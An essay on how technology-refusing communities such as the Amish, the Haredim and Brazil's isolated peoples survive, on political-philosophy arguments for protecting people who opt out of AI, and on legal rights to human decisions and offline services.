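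None of these understandings limits computing power, capability or research, and none allows inspectors into data centers. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was building its own supply, though he thought China was many years behind. As China builds that supply, any system for counting chips will depend more on access to Chinese factories. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs and the trade truce still to settle.

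## How communities that refuse technology survive today

The limits that Washington and Beijing have discussed would affect what companies build, but they wouldn't help anyone live without existing AI. According to Harding's *Bill Gates Says Some Will Live 'Like The Amish'*, the Microsoft co-founder said on a podcast in October 2026 that a lot of humanity "may choose not to live at the technological frontier" and mentioned the Amish as a small group that already lives this way. The Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) and the isolated peoples of the Brazilian Amazon also keep out technologies that their neighbors use. All three groups depend on outsiders, but in very different ways.

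### How an Amish district decides on a device

The Amish are a Christian group in rural North America who try to live apart from the wider world. They have no central authority. Each family belongs to a church district of 20 to 40 households, and each district has its own Ordnung, a set of rules on matters such as dress, work and technology.

Often a member with a business starts using a device before the district has a rule about it. Neighbors talk about the device, and the ministers watch how it affects family and church life. If people are worried, the members discuss it at a council meeting, which districts traditionally hold twice a year before communion. The website Peaceful Societies, summarizing research by Jameson Wetmore, quotes a minister who said they try to find out how an invention "will affect us as a people, as a community, as a church".

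In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes how one settlement dealt with cell phones. About 100 construction crews left the settlement every day and needed to make calls on the road. Several ministers feared that private text messages would encourage affairs and that smartphones would bring in pornography. The settlement adopted the "black-box phone", a landline phone that connects to the cellular network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It can't send texts or open websites. The whole crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the call.

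Other rules follow similar reasoning. Most Amish won't own a car but will ride in one. Workshops run their tools on compressed air, which can't power a television. Some businesses use a computer without an internet connection, or a service that turns emails into faxes. One congregation in Ohio bars smartphones and social media but allows e-bikes, flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access, according to Daily Intelligencer.

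Phones are harder to police than cars because people can hide them. *Tech-savvy Amish*, the historian David Weaver-Zercher's Anabaptist World review of Ems's book, describes an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against the internet but do little to stop business owners who use it discreetly. Ems often met people who owned a cell phone even though their church forbade it. She sees this as flexibility, while the psychologist Charles Jantzi has suggested that social media could eventually undermine Amish values.

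Some Amish people already use AI despite their churches' limits on technology. Lewis Wengerd, an Amish man in Holmes County, Ohio, whose church bans smartphones, called ChatGPT's toll-free number from his flip phone to research an excavating machine for his employer, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*. Other Amish people use AI to write emails, review contracts and track production. Daniel Wengerd, a minister and business owner, says, "We're not just opening the door to anything", though he also had ChatGPT help with a Valentine's note to his wife, according to Harrison Dupré's *Amish Romance*.

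Such use is still rare. Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have web access, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That is fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 39,000. But a district that approved flip phones years ago has now let in AI without deciding to. Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* argues that AI changes too quickly for communities to judge one product at a time. They may need to decide about the whole category first, as the Amish did when they rejected car ownership and then worked out when they could accept a ride.

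### How the Amish earn a living and grow

Farming alone can no longer support the Amish, because their families are large and land is scarce. Many now work in construction, make furniture or run shops, and Michigan Public (2013) reported that this shift had sped up their adoption of technology. Their customers are mostly outsiders, who expect to order and get answers as they would from any other firm.

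Selling something that outsiders want also gives the Amish bargaining power. In the 1950s and 1960s, Pennsylvania wanted dairies to collect milk every day, but the Amish refused Sunday collections. They produced so much milk that the state eventually accepted two collections on Saturday instead, as Markou recounts in *What The Amish Can Teach Us About Technology* (2015). The Amish also compromised by adopting battery-powered stirrers to meet the state's rules for cooling milk.

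The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, up 32% since 2017. It puts the doubling time at about 20 years, although at the latest year's growth rate of 2.5%, doubling would take 28 years. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of children join the church as adults. With five children per couple, the population would keep growing as long as more than 40% of the children stayed Amish.

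The Amish founded 43 new settlements in the past year, partly to find affordable farmland. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) reports that high land prices are driving families out of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the largest settlement. Several new church factions have also formed there, some much more open to technology.

### Two exemptions in American law

The Amish also need legal exemptions. Wisconsin fined three fathers $5 each for keeping their children out of school after eighth grade, although state law required attendance until age 16. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that enforcing this law against the Amish violated their freedom of religion.

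*Yoder* excuses Amish children from only the last years of compulsory schooling. The Court made the exception because the parents' beliefs were sincere, their faith was inseparable from a way of life some three centuries old, and the community trained its teenagers for work. The Court thought few other groups could show as much, and said a personal or philosophical objection to modern life would not be enough. In 2025 it relied on *Yoder* to let parents of other faiths withdraw their children from certain lessons, but those parents also objected on religious grounds. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part in *Yoder*, said the Court should have asked what the children wanted, which bears on whether a liberal state should grant such exemptions at all.

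The second exemption concerns Social Security, the federal pension and disability system. The Amish believe that members should care for one another and not rely on insurance. In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who refused to pay Social Security tax. In 1965 Congress let self-employed members of certain religious sects apply for an exemption. The sect must oppose such insurance, have existed continuously since the end of 1950 and provide for its dependent members. Applicants must also give up all Social Security and Medicare benefits.

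In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that an Amish employer had to pay Social Security tax for his workers. In 1988, Congress extended the exemption for self-employed members of qualifying sects to cases where the employer and the worker both belong to such sects. The Amish still pay income, property and sales taxes.

### The Haredim: strong schools, weak filters

About 1.45 million Haredim live in Israel, 14.3% of the population, according to the *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025). Haredi women have 6.5 children on average, and the Haredi population is growing by about 4.2% a year, fast enough to double in 17 years. Large Haredi communities also live in and around New York.

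Haredi leaders once hoped to keep the internet out of their communities entirely. In 2012 some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn it. Keene explains in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that the rabbis soon gave up on a total ban and accepted filters instead. Many Haredim now carry "kosher" phones, which filter the internet or have no browser. Haredi communities have meanwhile come to depend economically on online commerce, partly because it lets women work from home.

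Kosher phones fail to keep AI out, much as Amish rules do, because people can reach a chatbot by text message or an ordinary call. In Israel, a rabbis' committee blocks forbidden numbers, but American Haredim have no such system, according to Israel National News. In January 2026, rabbis meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, planned a communal fast against AI and discussed phones that would block it. They fear uncensored content, and they also believe that studying the Torah should take effort, which a chatbot removes. Other Haredi groups mocked the proposed ban, Byron writes in *The Jewish Case Against AI* (2026), and no central body can impose one on everyone.

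Twenty-five prominent rabbis signed a ban on AI chatbots in June 2023, according to Sapir's *Jewish technophobia an old story*. The ban seems to have had little effect. In *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, a member of a very conservative community in Israel told Shomrim that most people there have a content filter and everyone consults ChatGPT. Cahaner and Malach report that 69% of Israeli Haredim regularly use the internet, up from 28% in 2008.

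The Haredim have much more control over what their children learn. Their schools teach about 420,000 pupils, more than a quarter of those in Israel's Hebrew-language school system, and only 7% of these schools are state schools. Just 16% of Haredi boys take any of the national school-leaving exams, compared with 77% of Haredi girls and 86% of pupils in the state and state-religious systems. Many boys study religious texts full time into adulthood, which keeps them in the community but leaves them with few qualifications for well-paid work.

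The state covers part of the cost. The number of men in full-time religious study rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023, to about 169,000, and Cahaner and Malach think increased state support was the likely reason. Only 54% of working-age Haredi men have jobs. A third of Haredi families are poor, and Haredi households pay about a third as much as other households in income tax, social security and health insurance.

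State support for Haredi institutions depends on politics and the courts. In August 2026 a judge froze funds for these institutions because of apparent flaws in a parliamentary vote, as Bandel reports in *High Court freezes millions in coalition funds for ultra-Orthodox institutions, settlements* (2026). The High Court later released 286 million shekels for Haredi education, according to The Yeshiva World's *COURT VICTORY*.

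The dispute over military service is even larger. Most Haredi men don't serve, although Israel has been at war for much of the time since October 2023. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the government had no legal basis for exempting religious students from the draft. In September 2026 it unanimously struck down a law that had stopped the authorities from arresting Haredi draft evaders (Baruch, *Supreme Court unanimously strikes down law freezing arrests of haredi draft evaders*, 2026). One judge called the law "clear discrimination" (Jaffa, *Israeli Supreme Court strikes down ‘unconstitutional’ freeze on arrests*, 2026).

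The dispute will probably get harder to settle as the Haredim grow in number. They make up 23.5% of the Israelis eligible for military service, and the Israel Democracy Institute expects that share to reach 40% by 2050, according to All Israel News.

### Brazil's policy of no contact

Brazil's indigenous affairs agency, Funai, has collected more than 100 reports of isolated groups in the Amazon and confirmed fewer than 30. These peoples avoid outsiders, often because earlier encounters brought violence or disease. Government officials used to seek out such groups. In 1973 officials made contact with the Panará while the government was building a highway through Panará land, and within two years disease had reduced the Panará population from several hundred to about 80.

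In 1987 Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, stopped initiating contact with isolated groups. Its field teams now study satellite images, fly over the forest and look for footprints, shelters and gardens. Once they have evidence of an isolated group, Funai can issue a temporary order that bars outsiders from the land while the government decides on permanent protection. Staff at river guard posts try to stop intruders. Officials make contact only if a group seeks it or faces a grave threat, and they bring medical staff because the group has little immunity to common illnesses.

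Brazilian and international law support this policy in different ways.

| Legal support | What it grants | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's constitution, Article 231 (1988) | Permanent possession of lands that indigenous peoples traditionally occupy, and exclusive use of their soil, rivers and lakes | The federal government owns the land, and Congress can authorize mining after hearing the communities, which must receive a share |
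| Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (1989) | Land rights, and consultation in good faith on decisions that affect indigenous and tribal peoples | Binds only countries that ratify it, including Brazil but not the United States, and gives no general veto |
| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) | A standard of free, prior and informed consent, and protection from forced assimilation and removal | Not legally binding |

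Nobody can consult a people who avoid all outsiders, so Brazil treats their isolation as a choice to refuse contact. The constitution promises Indigenous peoples rights to the lands they traditionally occupy, but it leaves open to dispute which lands those are. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a requirement that a group must have occupied or been claiming its land in October 1988, when the constitution took effect, but Congress passed a law imposing the same date that year.

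Enforcement is dangerous and can come too late. In 2022, in the Javari Valley, where many isolated groups live, criminals murdered the British journalist Dom Phillips and Bruno Pereira, formerly Funai's leading official for isolated peoples. The same year, Funai found the body of a man who had lived alone in the forest for at least 26 years. Attackers, probably working for ranchers, had killed the rest of his people before Funai began guarding his land.

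### Illegal mining on Yanomami land

Most Yanomami have some contact with outsiders, but at least one isolated group lives in their territory. Brazil gave the territory permanent legal protection in 1992. It is larger than Portugal, has about 27,000 inhabitants, and contains gold and cassiterite, a tin ore.

Illegal miners entered Yanomami land in large numbers during the presidency of Jair Bolsonaro, who wanted to open indigenous land to mining. By 2022, Yanomami organizations estimated that about 20,000 miners were there. Hutukara, a Yanomami association, estimated that mining had damaged more than 5,000 hectares by the end of that year, about four times as much as in 2018. Miners polluted rivers with mercury, spread malaria and drove away game. Brazilian health researchers tested people in nine villages in 2022 and found that every participant had been exposed to mercury. Official data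 obtained by the news site Sumaúma showed that 570 Yanomami children under five died of preventable causes between 2019 and 2022.

President Lula da Silva declared a health emergency in January 2023 and sent in doctors, police and soldiers. By July 2026, the government estimated that the miners had lost 746 million reais through the destruction of their machinery (Marques, *Ações do governo na Terra Yanomami podem gerar prejuízos*, 2026). Federal forces carried out another 1,391 operations from July to October, disabling 10 aircraft and 15 airstrips (Brasil de Fato, *Ações federais retiram 10 aeronaves e 15 pistas do garimpo*, 2026). They also disabled 67 camps, 14 rafts and 15 boats (Vilanova, *Garimpo ilegal*, 2026).

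Mining on Yanomami land has declined, but weapons and conflict remain, and deaths are concentrated in the areas that miners invaded most heavily (Borges, *Garimpo inunda terra Yanomami com armas e causa mortes*, 2026). The profits are still tempting. Police are investigating a scheme suspected of laundering more than $48 million linked to illegal cassiterite (Gonçalves, *Terra Yanomami é alvo de esquema milionário de garimpo ilegal*, 2026).

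Shortly before Brazil's presidential runoff in October 2026, eight organizations warned that miners were dividing up plots on Yanomami land. Miners had reportedly phoned Yanomami people to say they would be back (Borges, *Yanomami denunciam invasões de garimpeiros perto do 2º turno*, 2026). The Yanomami had the same constitutional rights under Bolsonaro as under Lula, but only Lula's government made a serious effort to enforce them.

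### What helps a community survive

Five conditions seem to matter most. The entries in this table are rough judgments.

| Condition | Amish | Haredim in Israel | Isolated peoples in Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong and tolerant host state | Yes | Strong, but less tolerant over the draft | Tolerant in law, weak in remote areas |
| Work that outsiders pay for | Yes | Limited, so state support fills the gap | None, since they live off the land |
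| Control of land or schooling | Both | Schooling | Land, where the state enforces their rights |
| Many children, or most of them staying | Both | Many children | Too little is known |
| Little that outsiders want to take | Mostly | No, since the state wants soldiers and taxes | No, since many areas have gold, timber or farmland |

A community that lacks one condition for survival can sometimes make up for it with another. The Haredim earn too little to support their way of life, but their two main parties won 14.1% of the vote in 2022 and can bargain for money and exemptions. Isolated peoples have neither votes nor income, so they depend almost entirely on a government with which they have had no contact.

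Having children is important to a community's survival. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, made furniture that outsiders admired and lived under the same tolerant laws as the Amish, but they went from several thousand members in the 19th century to only a handful today. Still, three surviving groups can't show how often communities with the same advantages fail.

### Does the Amish example show that anyone can opt out?

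The Amish depend on modern technology, although people often cite them as proof that anyone who dislikes it can simply live without it. They are pacifists, but their country's armed forces deter invaders, and its police and courts protect their property. They pay drivers to take them to work and sell to customers who use computers. Many go to modern hospitals when they are seriously ill. A clinic in Lancaster County uses genetic testing to treat inherited disorders that are unusually common among Amish children, and no Amish community could have developed those tests by itself.

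Living this way also has drawbacks. Ems notes that Amish children get relatively little formal education, that churches enforce strict gender roles, and that shunning can devastate people who are expelled. Few outsiders join. The Amish therefore show that people raised in a close community can keep limits on technology, but they are weak evidence that an office worker could decide to do the same.

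A new community founded to avoid AI would also have a weaker legal position. It couldn't qualify for the Social Security exemption, which requires a sect to have existed since 1950, and if its objections weren't religious, *Yoder* wouldn't cover its schools. And it would have to find work that outsiders would still pay for. Gates expects robots to build houses and grow food, two of the main ways the Amish earn a living, so even their long-term survival is uncertain.

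Small communities are also easier to exempt from national obligations. Only about one American in 800 is Amish, so excusing them from Social Security or high school has little effect on the country. Israel has had much more trouble sustaining exemptions for the ultra-Orthodox, who make up a seventh of its population. If a large share of humanity chose to live like the Amish, as Gates suggests, far fewer people would be left to run hospitals, buy their furniture and guard borders.

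## Arguments for and against protecting those who decline to compete

The Amish, the Haredim and Brazil's isolated peoples won their protections in long disputes over religion, land and schooling. A community that formed next year to live without AI would have no such history, so it would have to persuade others to protect it. For decades, political philosophers have worked on the arguments it could use, mostly with cultural and religious minorities in mind.

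People disagree about how much a group that declines to compete can ask for. Tolerance means leaving the group alone, even if most people dislike how it lives. Subsidy means making its way of life affordable. Some claims fall between the two. The political theorist Jacob Levy, in *Classifying Cultural Rights*, lists exemptions from burdensome laws, assistance, self-government, and rules that restrict outsiders in order to protect a group's culture. A rule that keeps outsiders off a group's land involves no payment, but it can deprive them of a great deal. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argues in *Politics in the Vernacular* that even groups that want only to be left alone need accommodations from the state, such as exemptions or land claims.

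### Leaving people alone

Chandran Kukathas asks the least of the wider society. *The Liberal Archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. According to Norton's review of the book, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003), this freedom is valuable even to people who don't care about freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs whether or not they chose those beliefs freely. Kukathas pictures society as an archipelago of associations. Each sets its own rules, however illiberal, and anyone who objects can leave. The wider society must tolerate these associations and respect their members' freedom to leave, but it owes them no special rights.

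Robert Nozick reaches a similar position from a different premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argues that people differ too much for any single kind of community to be best for everyone. He names Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Henry Ford, among many others, and asks the reader to describe one society that would suit them all. His utopia is a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities but can't impose one on anybody else. A community inside it could ban books or make its members share everything equally.

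The central authority in Nozick's framework would stop communities from invading each other, settle their disputes and enforce each person's right to leave. Somebody would also have to make sure children knew about other ways of life. But the authority couldn't force one community to support another, and nobody would have a right to other people's help to live differently. Nozick imagines someone who dislikes sharing but lives in a world where almost everyone has joined a commune. That person may have no choice but to conform, yet nobody has violated his rights. The same reasoning would apply to someone who couldn't find an employer that worked without AI.

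### Giving a community the means to continue

Scott Alexander, who later worked on Plan A, asks for more in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014, reprinted by Slate Star Codex Abridged). He starts with a problem in the liberal rule that people may do whatever doesn't harm others. Cigarette billboards don't injure anyone directly, but they lead more people to smoke. If indirect harms like this count, every group has a reason to control how the others live.

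Alexander imagines a newly discovered chain of islands where like-minded people can settle under their own charters. A central government, UniGov, prevents wars and cross-border pollution. It also lets each community decide how much contact to have with outside media, so nobody may bring televisions to an island that has renounced them. UniGov teaches every child about the other islands and gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave. Alexander also suggests taxing richer communities to help poorer ones.

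If the rule about media covered AI, companies would have to keep their chatbots out of any community that refused them. Amish ministers can't currently force companies to do this.

Kymlicka's theory offers some groups much more than Alexander's and others much less. In *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, a critical survey of the theory, Kukathas sets out its two premises. The first is that people need a secure culture, with its own schools, media and economy, to give them meaningful choices. The second is that a minority can lose its culture through no fault of its own, because the majority outbids it for resources or outvotes it. Kymlicka therefore supports "external protections", which shield a group from outsiders' decisions, but opposes "internal restrictions", which stop its members from questioning tradition.

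Kymlicka (1998) argues in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* that ordinary individual rights don't provide this protection. A government can encourage settlers to move into a minority's homeland until they outnumber the original inhabitants, who keep their rights to vote and speak but lose collective control of their home. To prevent this, a minority might reserve land for its own use or make newcomers wait years before voting in local elections. Critics call such measures illiberal, but Kymlicka replies that Western countries restrict immigration for the same reason. Companies made rich by AI could also take over a homeland by buying the land.

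Kymlicka's theory gives the strongest rights to national minorities, peoples who had their own institutions and territory before a larger state absorbed them. Brazil's isolated peoples clearly qualify. Immigrant groups get exemptions and help with integration, because most immigrants chose to move. A village founded by former software engineers would have a weak claim, since Kymlicka's argument from equality concerns disadvantages that people didn't choose. Kukathas objects that choice doesn't separate groups so neatly, because refugees and the children of migrants didn't choose their position either. The same would be true of the engineers' children.

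| | Reason for protection | What the wider society owes | What it doesn't owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kukathas | People should be able to live by their consciences | Toleration and freedom to leave | Special rights |
| Nozick | No one community suits everyone | Defense, courts, freedom to leave, informed children | Support from other communities |
| Alexander | Groups that share one culture fight to control it | All of these, free travel out, and limits on outside influence | Full control over children's education |
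| Kymlicka | Freedom and equality require a secure culture | Land, self-government or exemptions, depending on the group | Help in restricting its own members |

### When nobody knows which way of life is best

Another argument for protecting people who refuse AI is that they might turn out to be right. Nozick argues more generally that nobody knows enough to design a good society in advance, so it is better to let people try many communities, leave the ones they dislike and copy the ones that work. This process also lets people return to an idea they once rejected if conditions change, which biological evolution can't easily do. Nozick adds that a variety of communities helps when conditions change greatly, much as genetic variety helps a species.

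Nobody has yet lived a whole life with AI tutors, companions and colleagues, so nobody knows what such a life does to people. Communities without AI would preserve skills that others might lose, such as teaching a child or diagnosing an illness unaided. If there is a 5% chance that a country will badly need those skills one day, and having them would then be worth $10 billion, preserving them is worth up to $500 million, even though the country will probably never need them.

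*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers and investors have put too much into autonomous systems meant to surpass humans. It favors supporting many different approaches, "an ecology rather than an eschatology", and notes that personal computers and the internet came from traditions that aimed to help people work together. This argument supports communities that want a different kind of AI at least as much as communities that want none.

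The argument from uncertainty justifies protecting a community only if the community preserves something useful. A village whose businesses rely on ChatGPT by telephone wouldn't preserve many skills, and a training program might preserve some of them more cheaply. It would also be hard to learn from comparing communities, because people who stay in an AI-free village probably differ from those who leave.

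Competition can also end the experiment too early. In Nozick's framework, a community fails when its members no longer want to live there, but in the process Dafoe describes, it can fail because it can no longer support itself, even if its members would gladly stay. If an AI-free town empties after its only factory closes, nobody learns whether life without AI was good. That is a reason to help such a town financially, at least for long enough to give it a fair trial.

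### Choosing technologies together

Brian Boyd makes a different case in *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024). "Amistics", a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*, refers to a culture's choices about "which technologies they would, and would not, make part of their lives". Every culture makes such choices, but the Amish are unusual in being aware of it.

Boyd thinks most people who discuss AI ethics speak for the wrong group. AI companies claim to act for all of humanity, and many of their critics speak for the oppressed. Neither approach gives a particular family or congregation guidance on how to live with AI. But individuals are often too weak to choose alone. Parents can more easily keep smartphones from their children if the children's friends don't have them either. Boyd therefore wants communities to decide first what kind of life they value and then which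 technologies would serve it, and to let other communities decide differently.

Boyd suggests that researchers build several AI systems, each grounded in a single tradition such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism. A community could then accept AI without also accepting a large company's judgment about how people should live. This is an argument for choosing deliberately, which may or may not lead a community to refuse AI.

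The proposal depends on communities whose members agree about what they value, and Boyd admits that many places have no such community. A public school district, for example, serves parents who want very different things from education. Even a close community may contain people who disagree with its decision, and Amistics doesn't settle how far the others may overrule them.

### Children and members who want to leave

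Philosophers call people with little power inside a protected group "minorities within minorities". In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Susan Moller Okin argued that group rights can strengthen men's control over women, because many customs concern marriage and the home, and because older men often speak for the group. Her argument also applies when a community's elders ban AI, since a woman who can't safely ask her neighbors for medical or legal advice may need to ask a chatbot in private.

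Children are a harder case because they never agreed to join. A post on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian, *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, describes the risk that parents in isolated communities neglect schooling so badly that their children know of no alternatives and couldn't cope outside. Brian Barry argued in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that the state should judge a child's education by the child's interests, not by whether the community needs the child to stay. Justice Douglas raised a similar concern in the Amish school case.

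Defenders of protection can reply that other children don't choose their upbringing either. A child who has had an AI companion since the age of three may find it very hard to live without one later. In *Culture Constrains*, a reply to Okin, the legal scholar Janet Halley argues more generally that raising a child in any culture implants that culture in the child. She notes that Kymlicka objects when religious groups take children out of public schools so they won't be "tempted to leave the sect", although every policy that preserves a culture through its children works in much the same way.

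A fairer test is whether an upbringing leaves a child able to choose another life as an adult. AI-free schools could teach children how AI works and what jobs outside require without letting AI do their schoolwork. Alexander's proposal would require lessons about other communities, taught by an outsider. Nozick sees the difficulty but doesn't resolve it, since some communities will consider such knowledge harmful.

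Adults can also have a legal right to leave that is hard to use in practice. In 1970, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that members expelled from a Hutterite colony for changing their religion had no right to a share of its property. Hutterites own their property in common, so a person can leave after decades of work with almost nothing. Someone who left an AI-free colony at 45 might also find that employers expected 20 years' experience working with AI.

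Alexander himself doubts that people use exit rights much. Americans can move to a state with different taxes, schools and gun laws by driving there and renting a room, but few move for political reasons because they have jobs, homes and families where they are. Nozick concedes that "don't join" is a stronger answer to a complaint than "leave", especially if the community has changed since the person joined. He suggests that new members sign a contract entitling them to compensation if the rules change.

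Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting conscience but think his theory doesn't protect it well enough. A member who comes to disagree with the community may have to choose between following their conscience and keeping their family. No law can fully remove that risk, since relatives can't be forced to stay close. But a government can pay for housing and training for people who leave, and require colonies to give them some of the property they helped build. A usable right to leave therefore costs money, even if the community asks for none.

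### What outsiders pay

Exemptions for a minority can also be unfair to everyone else. If Haredi men don't serve in the army, other Israelis serve longer. Barry thought a group's beliefs were rarely a good reason to excuse it from a law important enough to bind everyone. If the law isn't that important, he thought the government should usually relax it for everyone.

This objection could help people who refuse AI for non-religious reasons. Suppose a government requires every dairy to test its milk with AI. Barry's reasoning suggests that if a laboratory test is just as safe, every dairy should be free to use that test instead, whatever the owner believes. It also suggests that if only AI testing is safe enough, even the Amish should have to use it.

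Kymlicka would add that the majority's choices already favor the majority. Public holidays usually follow its calendar, and schools teach in its language, so an exemption may only offset an advantage that most people don't notice they have. This reply is good when an exemption makes up for a burden the state created, but weaker when the exemption leaves other people to do dangerous work.

Protection can also harm the people it is meant to help. A government might pay a village to stay as tourists like it, or a community might come to depend on grants that a court can freeze, as happened to Haredi institutions in Israel. The philosopher Alan Patten's *Cultural Success* distinguishes a right to have one's culture succeed from a right to fair treatment while trying to make it succeed, and finds a right to success generally implausible. On this view, the state should give a community a fair chance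 but let it change or even disappear if its members lose interest. Secure ownership of land leaves a community freer to change than a yearly grant that officials can cancel if they dislike the changes.

### A farming district loses its market

Imagine a district of 400 family farms that refuse AI. Each sells $200,000 worth of food a year at a cost of $170,000, which leaves the family $30,000. Farms elsewhere adopt AI, their costs fall and the market price drops by 20%. Each family now takes in $160,000 and loses $10,000 a year. They can't go on for long, even though nobody has trespassed on their land or banned their way of farming.

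Restoring the farmers' old income would cost $40,000 per farm, or $16 million a year for the district. Lower prices save buyers of the district's food the same $16 million, so a subsidy would return those savings to the farmers. Consumers would still keep the much larger savings on food from everywhere else.

Tolerance gives the farmers the right to keep farming at a loss, but Kukathas's theory offers them nothing for the lost income. Nozick would say that customers may buy from whomever they like. He gives the example of the conductor Arturo Toscanini, whose musicians had no right to a say in whether he retired, even though they could lose their jobs if he did. Kymlicka's theory would help if the farmers were a national minority whose land richer outsiders were buying up. Alexander's suggestion of taxing richer communities could pay for the subsidy, but he mentions it only briefly, in a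 discussion of racial separation.

Even on Nozick's view, the farmers would have a claim if their losses had a different cause. If a neighboring data center illegally drained their wells, they could demand compensation for the damage to their property. They could also object if the law, without good reason, required AI-generated records for food sales. Nozick acknowledges that unjustified laws elsewhere in society can ruin an experiment that would have succeeded if everyone were free to cooperate with it.

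Lower prices are different, because markets impose such losses all the time. A translator whose clients switch to AI also loses a livelihood, and it would be hard to justify giving the farmers a permanent income but not the translator. The farmers can fairly ask for the same unemployment insurance, retraining or basic income as the translator, without having to adopt AI to qualify. If the public wants the district to survive beyond that, it could pay the farmers to keep rare skills and seeds alive. The farmers would then earn the money by providing a service, and the public could decide whether that service was worth $16 million.

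AI could also make such a payment easier to afford. If the national economy grew 10% a year for 20 years, $16 million would fall to about 15% of its original share of national output. But the payment would probably have to rise, because AI-run farms would keep cutting prices and bidding up the cost of land.

### A community that builds dangerous AI

The arguments for protecting a community that refuses AI don't extend to one that builds an AI system it can't control, because refusing AI mostly affects the community itself, while an uncontrolled system puts everyone at risk. Alexander's UniGov allows almost any way of life on an island but uses its army, if necessary, against an island whose carbon emissions threaten the others. Dangerous AI would be a clearer case for intervention than carbon, since a single island could do all the damage.

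Small risks also add up quickly. If 50 communities each ran a project with a 1% yearly chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be about 39%. Each community might find its own 1% risk acceptable in return for the project's benefits, but people in every other community would bear the same danger without receiving those benefits.

Uncertainty doesn't favor letting communities experiment either. People can learn from experiments in living because the failures stay small. If a commune collapses, its members move elsewhere and others avoid its mistakes, but nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Boyd, who wants communities to make most decisions about AI for themselves, also supports a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

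The same principle can count against people who refuse AI. If hospitals came to rely on AI to detect new epidemics, a community that refused to report its illnesses could put its neighbors in danger. Those neighbors could reasonably require the community to send samples to an outside laboratory, but not to use AI for anything else.

An authority has to enforce these limits, and one strong enough to find and stop a secret AI project on any island would also be strong enough to overrun an island of farmers. It would probably use advanced AI itself. Nozick recognizes the problem of controlling a central authority but says he has nothing new to add to the standard remedies, such as federalism and checks and balances.

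## Personal rights and local votes against AI

People can turn down some uses of AI without founding a community or waiting for a treaty. Several laws already let individuals insist on a human decision or an offline service, and towns can refuse the data centers that run AI.

### The right to a human decision

The best-known of these rights is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies only to decisions that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, such as a bank's software rejecting a loan application.

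A company or public body may still leave such a decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require these to include human review. The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, reads the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, which matters because people often don't know that a machine made the decision.

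The word "solely" is Article 22's main weakness, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Courts have made this harder. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to dismiss several drivers had been little more than symbolic. That December, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. But the article still allows an official to follow an AI's recommendation after seriously considering it.

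The right could also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation that would make automated decisions easier and, according to AK Europa (2026), move away from the general ban. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but that talks on the final law can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

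### Offline services, cash and human contact

Two Swiss cantons have gone further, at least in law. On June 18, 2023, about 94% of voters in Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes "the right to an offline life" (*le droit à une vie hors ligne*). Neuchâtel's voters approved a similar right on November 24, 2024, with about 91% in favor. These rights mainly bind public authorities, so a resident could use them to argue that a cantonal office must accept a paper form, but would have a much weaker case against a bank or an employer. The wording doesn't specify how many counters an office must staff or how long someone using paper forms may have to wait.

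Laws that protect cash keep another offline option open. Massachusetts has barred shops from refusing cash since 1978. Two Germans who wanted to pay their broadcasting fee in cash took their case to the EU's Court of Justice. It ruled in January 2021 that governments may limit cash payments in the public interest if the limits are proportionate. A German federal court decided in 2022 that the broadcaster had to accept cash only from people who couldn't get a bank account, so the two men, who had accounts, lost.

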